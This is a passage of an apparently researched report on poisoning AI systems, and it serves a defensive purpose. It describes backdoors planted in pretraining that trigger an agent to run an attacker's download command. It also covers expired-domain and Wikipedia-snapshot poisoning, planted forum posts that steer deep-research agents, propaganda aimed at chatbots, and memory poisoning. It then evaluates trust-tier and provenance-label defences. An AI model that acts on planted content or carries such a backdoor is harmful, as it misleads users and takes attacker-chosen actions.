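Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted documents could make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data for post-training, the later stage that turned the models into agents by teaching them to follow instructions and use tools.

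When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and for 10.5% if it was a rare string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which makes the attack look more successful in both cases. The researchers justify this criterion by noting that a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times.

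At 0.1% of the data, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, with the rare string. The agent then produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run at 0.1%. This was a single run, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had only a weak effect, which suggests the number required depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. The experiment doesn't show whether the count or the percentage matters for this attack, because all three models trained on the same amount of data.

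Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found that later training could work much better. They fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 and almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples trained the models to do the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not include the right corrections.

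The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that post-training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

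A difference between the two attacks may explain this. The bias needs no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may weaken it along with the model's other behaviors. The agent backdoor depends on a trigger that clean post-training data presumably doesn't contain. Neither experiment shows what happens in the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, at 13 billion parameters.

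### Counting by question or by behaviour

In retrieval, the attacker needs separate texts for each question, because the search rarely selects a text on another subject. Zou and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions they had not targeted. The search returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker using five texts per question would need 500 texts to falsify 100 answers.

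In training, the attacker needs separate documents for each behaviour. The 250 documents trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, and this worked on 300 test passages that were not among the planted documents. One model can learn several behaviours at once, as Clarke and colleagues showed by giving a single model five backdoors, each linking a different name to a different language.

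The attacks also differ in how they reach a user. A customer activates the retrieval attack by asking an ordinary question about descaling. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so an attacker who uses a rare string must also get that string in front of the model. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, the attacker may not have to supply it, because the user's own request may contain it.

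Both counts include only documents that have already reached the store. Crawlers and filters discard much of what an attacker posts. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments would have to target between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 of them into a training store.

Spot checks are unlikely to find planted documents once they are in a retrieval corpus. A random 1% sample of the Natural Questions corpus contains about 27,000 texts, but has only a 5% chance of including any of the five planted ones. A random 1% sample of a training store has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 planted documents, but a sample that size from the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo 3 developers kept would contain 97 million. A reviewer would also have to recognise the planted document and then find the others.

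The share of planted documents a filter must remove depends on how many the attacker planted. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 planted documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. If the attacker had planted 10,000, the filter would have had to remove 99% to leave the same number. Retrieval allows less room for error. A filter that catches four of five planted texts leaves one, and a single planted text among four legitimate ones still changed the answer about half the time.

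## Sources that outsiders can edit

The experiments with five texts and 250 documents started with the planted text already in the store. Outside a laboratory, someone has to get it there first, which takes no break-in if the store draws on places open to everyone, such as a web address that is up for sale, an encyclopedia article, a comment box or a forum thread. How much of the planted text would reach a model varies greatly between these routes.

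### Web addresses for sale

Anyone who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset that links to it. The maintainers of image datasets often publish only each picture's address and a caption, because hosting the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers may download the pictures years later, after a domain's new owner has replaced them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address.

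The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022 and priced the ones for sale. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had expired in the meantime.

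Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people still download images from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M and training a model on the result. The domains behind those images would have cost $1,000 in total. Altering only 0.00025% of the dataset made the model misclassify the target image 60% of the time.

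The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only real match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, which let downloaders detect changed files. Three datasets released in 2023, after the researchers first disclosed the attack, had no hashes.

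### Edits that outlast their correction

Wikipedia is free to edit, and although editors undo most vandalism within minutes, a false sentence can still end up in the data that developers collect. Developers use snapshots, complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, Wikimedia began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order for nearly a day. Anyone could predict roughly when a given article would be copied and insert a false sentence just before. The snapshot would keep the sentence even if an editor removed it ten minutes later. The researchers call this frontrunning poisoning. Such an edit can matter for years, because developers may keep using an old snapshot, as Olmo 3's developers did.

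The researchers made no edits themselves. They used public edit histories to work out how accurately someone could predict the copying time and how quickly editors undo changes. An edit gets into the snapshot if it comes before the copy and nobody reverts it in between:

share of edits that get in = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance of a revert before the copy)

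The attacker has to make the edit before the page is copied, but late enough that it isn't reverted first. The attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, and about 32% of the reverted edits in the histories had lasted longer than that. With the timing that best balances the risks of being reverted and missing the copy, the formula gives 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues describe this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but reaching it would mean editing every article, and they expect rate limits and IP bans to get in the way. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets in, and as an estimate of that chance it is fairly cautious. The researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, but they assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the copying time was uncertain. They also allowed only one attempt per article,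 although an attacker who cares about one article can try again at the next snapshot.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest reached 25.3%. Copying a small edition takes less time, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones. The researchers suggested that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until editors have had time to correct it.

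### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest comes from the wider web, where many sites publish reader comments under articles. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training store. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the shares of comments that pass each of three stages.

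| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 0.034 |
| The comment is still there after software has extracted the page's text | 0.719 |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 0.055 |

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first share comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl's archive. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software and filters that the Olmo developers had used. The last share is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% of the pages passed simple rules about length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English text, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter.

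These filters evaluate the page as a whole. Pages with planted comments passed at nearly the same rate as pages with their original ones (5.5% against 7.2%), and having GPT-4.1 improve the planted comments over several rounds did not raise the rate significantly. A comment giving a false descaling interval would therefore be more likely to pass if it appeared under a well-written review of coffee machines. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering, or filter them separately.

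To get 250 comments into the store at this rate, an attacker would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments (190,000 × 0.034). An attacker who could recognise a comment section in advance could skip the other pages. But many sites require an account. In a separate count of pages with comments, only about 23% had a form that anyone could use without one. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators, which would raise the number of attempts needed.

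Advertisements turned out not to work as a way to insert text, although anyone with a budget can place them on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 93% were empty, because a script fills them only when a browser displays the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside frames that keep their contents separate from the page's text. About 6% of the slots held ordinary text, none of it written by an advertiser. The test covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, so sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text, could still get through.

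### What 250 comments would achieve

The figure of 190,000 pages combines results from two experiments that aren't closely comparable. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted to make a model produce gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of the length that Graf and colleagues tested has about 50. The comments were also readable sentences, and nobody has shown that gibberish would pass the same quality filter as easily.

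Planted gibberish is also less likely to survive if the developer has a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on several kinds of planted text. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of the documents. In an attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70%, but the trigger meant to activate it survived in only 7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting thus removes most backdoors that depend on a strange string, but it would probably leave a wrong descaling interval in place.

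Readable claims are the text most likely to get through, and no experiment supports the number 250 for them. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try between seven and eight million pages. A smaller dose might also work.

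After pretraining on data that included the 10,000 comments, the model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the gap to 2.3 percentage points. As the previous section described, tuning weakened the effect less in smaller models. Comments that resembled a chat transcript left a small bias in the two largest models even after tuning. Comments written as ordinary prose, as real ones usually are, left practically none at a hundred times the smallest dose.

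Comments can therefore reach a training store in useful numbers, but there is only weak evidence that they can change what a finished model tells its users. The figure of 190,000 pages is best treated as an estimate of the effort needed to get 250 short, readable comments into one developer's data.

### Forum posts in search results

A comment can influence an answer much sooner through live retrieval. Deep-research agents split a user's question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source systems on 176 questions and found that their searches kept leading to the same pages. A post on one of those pages can therefore influence the report, even though the agent reads many other sources and the outsider doesn't know which searches it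 will run.

The questions covered 11 subjects, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. User-generated content made up between 17% and 23% of the pages that the three systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from the discussion site Reddit. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 subjects had a user-generated page that turned up for two or more questions. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

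To simulate an attack, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent, so they never posted anything on the web. For each subject they picked the user-generated page that came up most often and added about 13 words to its snippet. The words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. An agent may then receive the altered snippet (exposure), cite the page it came from (citation) and name the invented product in its report (mention). These are the shares of all runs:

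| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, counting only runs with exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For STORM, the overall mention rate is 0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37. Counting all runs, between 22% and 37% of the reports named the invented product. The study's abstract says that 38–51% of reports cited the planted text, but those figures are the mention rates in the last row of the full results, which exclude runs where the agent never saw the text.

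That is still a high rate for one altered page, especially as the test included the step that Zou and colleagues skipped by putting their texts straight into the corpus. The result depended heavily on the subject. No run on weight-loss supplements retrieved the altered page, because few user-generated pages recur in those searches. When the planted text reached the agents, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of runs, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might repeat planted claims less often.

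The snippet test favours the attacker in one respect, because in practice a search engine decides which words of a page appear in the snippet. In a second test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added to the end of up to three threads per subject. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of the reports named the product. A customer who adds a post to a long thread about descaling could influence an agent's answer even if most of the thread is correct.

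People have also tried this attack outside the laboratory. After Zhang and colleagues published a draft, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through its posts, and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements with little or no good evidence behind them. The agent saw the planted snippet in 99 runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46, or 10% of all runs.

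None of these tests measured how long a planted post would survive moderation. Moderators can be quick, but they can also miss a careful contributor for years. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant putting false recommendations on the live web. For these agents, they could see only which pages a report cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may retrieve fewer such pages or read them without citing them, so the low figure doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

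### Testing three defences

An organisation can keep user-generated content out of the search results. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites in Co-STORM, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, and had a separate model score the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is little evidence of that.

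The researchers have good reason not to rely on that score, since it mostly reflects how well the model writes, whatever its sources. It would barely change if blocking removed the one forum post that explains how to free a jammed water tank. Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so a typical report drew on about ten pages instead of 12 or 13. A fixed list of eight sites also misses every other site where the public can write, such as the coffee machine manufacturer's own forum.

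**Filtering by fluency.** Some older attacks on retrieval used computer-tuned strings that ranked highly but read as nonsense, so a filter could catch them by their high perplexity. The planted recommendations were ordinary sentences written by a language model, and 300 snippets containing them had lower perplexity on average than 300 clean ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted and one clean snippet, the planted one would have the lower perplexity about 68% of the time. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove real users' posts first. Two related measures did no better.

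Checking finished reports for unusual ones would not catch a manipulated report, because it differs from a clean one by only a sentence or two. The researchers found that a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same subject were to one another.

They also considered having a model check each user-generated snippet for signs of manipulation. This would increase model calls by 7–11%, but they don't estimate how many planted snippets it would catch. Of the defences they tried, only blocking stopped the attack, but it also excluded useful posts.

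### Websites written for machines

Website owners can get material into AI training and retrieval stores if a crawler or search engine picks up their site, without needing a comment box. The Pravda network publishes pro-Kremlin material this way on a very large scale. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the network has 182 domains and subdomains aimed at at least 74 countries and regions, but they are awkward to use and attract few human readers. Many researchers have concluded that its real audience is AI systems.

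NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated these claims 33% of the time. They took this as evidence that the network was succeeding in a deliberate attempt to influence AI systems. Researchers often call such attempts LLM grooming.

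Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the number and the explanation. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeated them from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those citations came with a warning or appeared alongside conflicting reports, and just four supported the claim. All 34 citing answers came from narrowly worded prompts, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers based on stories found only on Pravda sites.

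They conclude that the cause was data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. They argue that if the grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They also fault NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for mixing answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

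Their figures help correct the impression that a third of all answers about Russia contain propaganda. But the two explanations are compatible. The chatbot cited a Pravda page because the data void left it nothing better to cite, and the page was there because of the network's activity. A planted page also does not need to appear across all kinds of prompts to have an effect. As the retrieval experiments showed, it competes only with other text on the same subject, so an attacker does best where there is little such text. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void, for example by inventing an event that no reliable outlet would report.

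GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. It describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites covered the subject and mainstream outlets barely did. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70% repeated the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes said that it had, sometimes that Russia claimed it had, and sometimes that there was no evidence.

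The British think tank Demos tested AI models with false stories from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread its propaganda, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI replied that the model tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. A smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network among the sources in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

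| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, reported by Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mixture of broad and narrow claims | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| NDR, reported by Centrum.cz | 30 queries | 2 cited Pravda |
| Demos, reported by Lasi.lv | 50 stories from a sanctioned foundation | 16.6% could spread the propaganda |
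| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

The tests used different models and counted different things, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in results. None of the tests shows how often ordinary users ask such questions.

All of them also tested answers, most of which drew on live search, so they reveal little about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl instead. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew future models, but a page in the archive may never reach a training store, as the lab's own tests illustrate. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta,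 the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it could continue them. The model reproduced a false story from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from a second Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Most Pravda articles are too recent for Llama to have learned from them, so the test could not determine whether the network has influenced any model's training.

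A third operation, a group of Chinese websites, loads its text with a script, so Common Crawl happened to save the pages without the text, as it had with the advertisements. The same sites also carried paid press releases as plain text, and Llama could reproduce one of them nearly verbatim.

Developers can easily block the network's domains in live search, but its material also appears on sites that few of them would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda pages among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. GDI tested a block list of 191 sites on Claude with 34 matched pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 under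 one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but blocking the known sites clearly did not eliminate the claims.

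## Sorting sources by trust

Trust tiers give every source a label that determines which checks its content must pass and what the organisation may do with it. A block list excludes only the sources it names and treats all others equally, so a false claim can still arrive through a site that nobody has listed.

### What a trust label asserts

A useful trust label depends on four facts about a source: who can write to it, who reviews changes, how errors get corrected, and which subjects these controls cover. Five technical writers can edit the coffee machine's manual, a colleague approves each change, and the department replaces faulty editions in the index. These controls cover what the manual says about the machine, but not what it says about, say, the hardness of a customer's tap water. Anyone can post on the forum, nobody reviews posts before they appear, and a mistake stays until someone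 happens to object.

None of these facts shows that a particular descaling interval is right. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) makes this distinction for Aegis, a memory system for agents, which labels memories by the channel through which they arrived, not by whether they are accurate. Such labels are practical because staff can find out who has write access without knowing the answer to every question. But a label only changes the odds that an item is correct, so the forum post about freeing a jammed water tank may still be the best advice anywhere, and the manual may contain a typing error.

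### Biba's integrity model

Military computers of the 1970s had formal rules about who could read secrets. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, set out matching rules about who could change data. One of its examples is a database of roads between American states. Many unimportant programs may read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to alter it, which a single secrecy label can't express.

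The model gives an integrity level to every file and to every running program. A file's level reflects how much damage sabotage would do, and a program's level depends mainly on how far its user can be trusted not to commit any. Writing I for the level, the "strict integrity" version has two main rules:

a program may read a file only if I(program) ≤ I(file)

a program may change a file only if I(file) ≤ I(program)

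A third rule stops a program from calling another one with a higher level. If a program copies data from file A to file B, both main rules apply, so I(B) ≤ I(program) ≤ I(A). The same holds for a chain of copies of any length, so data can never move from a lower level to a higher one. In the support department, a program that reads the forum could not edit the manual.

The price is that many files become unreadable. A chatbot at the manual's level could never look at a forum post. Biba's low-water-mark version allows the reading but lowers the program afterwards:

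new I(program) = the lower of I(program) and I(file)

After reading the forum, the chatbot could still write notes at the forum's trust level but could no longer change the manual. Biba described this as "rather disagreeable" in practice, because a program could lose access to files it needed and regain it only by restarting. For a chatbot, restarting means beginning a new session with an empty prompt.

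Another version, the ring policy, restricts only changes. Programs may read anything but must check it themselves. Most support chatbots similarly can't edit the manual, but they use whatever the search returns without checking it.

Biba also described an audit that gives each file a "current corruption level", the lowest level of any information that could have influenced it, without blocking anything. This is the closest match for a retrieval corpus or an agent's memory, where software keeps producing new items from old ones and staff need to know what went into each.

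### Four tiers

The scheme below applies these ideas to the manufacturer, with tier 1 as the most trusted. An action here means something with an effect outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund or ordering a part.

| Tier | Examples | Checks before admission | Permitted uses | Review of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owned and reviewed | The manual; the returns policy | Confirm the author's identity and a second person's approval | Training, retrieval and triggering actions | Yearly, and whenever the product changes |
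| 2. Contracted supplier | A supplier's parts catalogue | Confirm that the files are those the supplier sent; inspect unusual changes since the last delivery | Training and retrieval; actions only after an employee or a tier 1 record confirms the value | Every six months, and after any break-in at the supplier |
| 3. Moderated public source | Wikipedia; a forum whose moderators approve posts | Wait until moderators have had time to act; screen each item; compare safety advice with tier 1 | Retrieval with the source shown; training after filtering; no actions | Every three months |
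| 4. Open public source | The customer forum; fan sites; email from strangers | Screen each item and hold back anything doubtful | Retrieval where higher tiers have no answer, with a warning; pretraining after filtering, but no fine-tuning; no actions | Monthly |

No study has compared review intervals, so the ones in the table are starting points. They get shorter further down because more people can change a public source without telling the department.

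A source's tier depends on who can write to it, regardless of who owns the server. The manufacturer runs the customer forum, but strangers write the posts, so it belongs in tier 4. Email from outside the company also belongs in tier 4, even though it sits in an internal mailbox, as EchoLeak showed. The internal wiki that 200 employees can edit is harder to place. It lacks the review that tier 1 requires, but the company knows every author and can hold them to account, so tier 2 is a reasonable choice.

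A source may also deserve different tiers for different subjects. Biba allowed for this by having a label list compartments, such as logistics or budget control, alongside the level. The coffee machine's manual would be tier 1 for descaling but would not count as a source on import duties.

The column on uses matters most for actions, where a mistake is hardest to undo. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) grade actions similarly in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their design, outside content can justify looking something up, but only the user's own history can justify navigating to a page. A purchase, a password change or any other action with an outside effect needs a confirmation that the system itself has recorded.

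For training, the right rule depends on how much text the developer needs. A company that fine-tunes a support model on a few thousand examples can leave out tier 4, but a developer who trains a model from scratch needs it, because nearly all the text in a collection such as Dolma 3 comes from the open web.

### How a label passes to new items

Suppose a model summarises the manual's descaling chapter together with a forum post on the same subject. The summary takes the tier of its least trusted input:

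tier of the summary = max(1, 4) = 4

A summary of a confidential draft and a forum post should be treated as untrusted, like the post. Averaging the two sources' trust levels would be wrong because the one sentence a customer acts on may come entirely from the post. NSA recommends a similar rule for sensitivity, with an AI system's output classified at the level of its input, so the summary is also confidential.

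Text can also influence a result without appearing in it. Suppose an agent reads the forum and, if a post mentions a recall, sends customers a recall notice from the manual. Every word of the notice is tier 1, but a stranger's post triggered it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep results between requests, covers this case by giving each step the combined labels of its inputs and of the conditions that led to it. The step that sends the notice would then carry the forum's tier 4 label, which isn't trusted enough for sending notices.

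Chunks and their vectors take the tier of the document they come from. This rule is simple to apply to the manual, but not to a web page with customer comments below an article. The software must either label the article and the comments separately or give the whole page the comments' lower tier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of what unit to label among the open difficulties. It suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from, but that is too coarse to separate an article from its comments.

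Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written, gets the tier of the least trusted document in the model's prompt. Applied strictly, the rule would put everything the model writes in tier 4, because the model itself learned from the open web. Most organisations will have to accept the model as a tool and count only the prompt. This leaves a gap, because generated text can carry a behaviour that no reader would notice, as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers did. Staff can at least find the examples later if the organisation records which model wrote them and with what instructions.

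### Memory poisoning

An attacker who gets a false statement into an agent's memory can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Karunanidhi measured this effect on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well assistants remember long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, for instance that a user with 20 playlists had 15. These exchanges made up only 1.2% of those stored, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

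Aegis screens everything before storing it. The screening caught 83% of the planted instructions in one test, but in a separate test it rejected none of the 360 false exchanges, because they contained no instructions to detect.

The label survived in that test, so the agent could have used it, but labels are often lost. Many agents condense what they read into short notes, which can change who the words seem to come from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a web page that says to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors, which the agent stores as the user's own workflow. Similarly, an agent that reads the fan site's altered manual might note that "the user descales once a year".

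The researchers had six small open models write such notes without asking them to track sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs, 95.8% to 100% of the notes in the attack cases presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. A filter for planted instructions did not help, because the rewriting had removed anything that looked like an instruction. In another set of tests, attacks on one of the models succeeded 93% of the time with or without the filter.

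*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two more ways untrusted content can lose its label. A trusted tool may repeat untrusted text, as when an order system returns what a customer typed in the comments field. An attacker may also plant several items that appear to confirm one another. Across eight models, attacks using these methods or the agent's own summaries succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent. Scoring the content for trustworthiness made no difference. Tracing each note back to the items it was derived from reduced the rate only to 47%, because a paraphrase can break the trail.

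Louck's remedy labels each item with its origin when the agent writes it, in a field that the model can't edit, and copies the label to everything derived from that item, including the output of any tool that used it. No attack succeeded against this design, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues had the same result with a similar one. Both designs assume that the first label is correct, and both protect only the agent's actions. Louck reports that planted memories still influenced ordinary answers under every defence tested, so a protected agent would not order the wrong part on a stranger's word but might still repeat the wrong descaling interval.

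### Why everything sinks, and what may raise it

Strict inheritance has a cost that Biba foresaw: items can fall but never rise, until everything has the lowest level in the system. It happens quickly. Say the chatbot retrieves five passages per question, and each has a 20% chance of being tier 4. The share of answers that end up in tier 4 is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the chatbot saves those answers as notes and later draws five of them at a time, the share rises to 1 − 0.33⁵, or more than 99%. The label is then useless for making decisions because nearly every item carries it.

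*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) accepts this drawback in its basic design, where a response takes the labels of everything in the prompt. It calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. It also describes a way to narrow the label by finding the messages that influenced the response, generating it again from those alone, and counting only their labels. If the forum post made no difference to the summary, the model generates the second version without it, and that version can stay in tier 1. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring a passage's influence by slightly changing its numerical representation and seeing how far the model's output shifts. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, combining all the labels is the only safe assumption for now.

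Narrowing a label corrects an overestimate of what went into an item, whereas raising one means trusting something that did come from a weak source. Raising a label therefore needs evidence from outside that source. A post can't be moved to a higher tier because it is well written or says that the manufacturer has approved it. Louck accepts either confirmation of the value by at least two independent trusted parties, such as a company's own register and its bank, or the user's authorisation of the specific action. This authorisation works once and names the tool, the value and the amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

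*PerMIT* (2026) also relies on the user to confirm the exact value, but the confirmation stays valid for that value and tool as long as the system keeps its copy. Users are interrupted less often, but a mistaken approval lasts longer. Two other designs restrict how software can raise trust labels without a person. *APPA* (2026) limits in advance how far an automatic classifier may raise a label. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an instruction to raise a label has no effect if untrusted data caused the program to reach it, so planted text cannot cause its own label to be raised.

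A scheme that has no way to raise trust labels prevents some legitimate tasks from being completed. When Louck removed the option of raising labels, no attacks got through, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

In the support department, the simplest way to move the forum's method for freeing the water tank to tier 1 is for a technical writer to try it and, if it works, add it to the manual. The manual entry is a new tier 1 item, and the writer is responsible for it. The forum post stays in tier 4, along with everything else its author has written.

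### Excluding weak sources or giving them less weight

A system can use tiers to exclude content altogether or just to rank it lower. Karunanidhi's tests suggest that the second option is harder to get right than it looks. Aegis ranks memories by adding a trust bonus to the similarity score:

score = a × similarity + b × trust + other terms

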